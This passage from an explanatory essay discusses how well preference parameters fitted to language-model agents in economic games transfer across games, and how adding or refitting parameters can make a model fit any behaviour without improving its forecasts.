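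Abels and colleagues attribute most of the gain in log loss to the perfect agent's overconfidence, which doesn't affect its accuracy. Forecasts of the players' payoffs and the environmental outcome were less reliable. They improved whenever the parameters came from the collective-risk dilemma and got worse whenever parameters from the common-pool dilemma were used in the public goods game.

This is better evidence of transfer than the experiments in which preferred prizes failed to improve the models' writing. One reason is that the utility function ranks the available actions directly in all three games, so the forecaster needs no separate theory of effort. The games are also quite alike, since they use the same tokens and range of choices, present the task as a matter of community interest and disclose the partner's rule. The same persona text appears in both games, so part of the transfer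 may come from the models following the same instructions twice.

Abels and colleagues used one wording for each game and each persona, so it is unknown whether the parameters would hold under a different wording. Rewording changed the fitted preferences in several earlier experiments. Abels and colleagues also did not test the model with partners whose rules it has to infer.

### The cost of more parameters

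Adding parameters to a model never worsens its best fit to past choices, but it can let the model fit any behaviour. For example, if an agent keeps contributing 5 when its supposed preferences favour 10, an analyst can attribute this to repetition, short planning, discounting or lapses.

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, propose a way to measure this flexibility. They generate random hypothetical data that meet basic requirements, such as people preferring more money to less, and check how well a model can fit the data. A model that fits almost all such data well is not restrictive, so its good fit to real data is unsurprising. This is similar to checking how often random choosers pass GARP. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) extends the measure and notes that a model's form cannot be more restrictive than the form of any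 of its special cases. Adding an error parameter therefore cannot make a model's form more restrictive. Overall restrictiveness also depends on the probability distribution over the parameter values, so a more general model can still be more restrictive overall than its special case if its distribution is narrow enough.

New data limit this freedom. A forecaster who attributes half of an agent's choices to lapses has to spread half of the probability evenly over all the actions next time, and will score badly if the agent was following a rule. Abels and colleagues fit eight free parameters to up to 1,400 plays of each game by a given model and persona, so memorising the data is not much of a concern. Their held-out results show that the extra parameters capture recurring patterns. But the comparisons remove several kinds of error at once, so they don't show which of the five kinds a forecaster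 needs to include.

Refitting also adds parameters, but less visibly. Yamin and colleagues use only three costs, but they estimate them again for every prompt. If any change in behaviour can be explained by a change in the costs, the costs will describe the model well under every prompt already tried. But they will be of little help in predicting its behaviour under a new prompt unless the forecaster can say beforehand how that prompt will change them.
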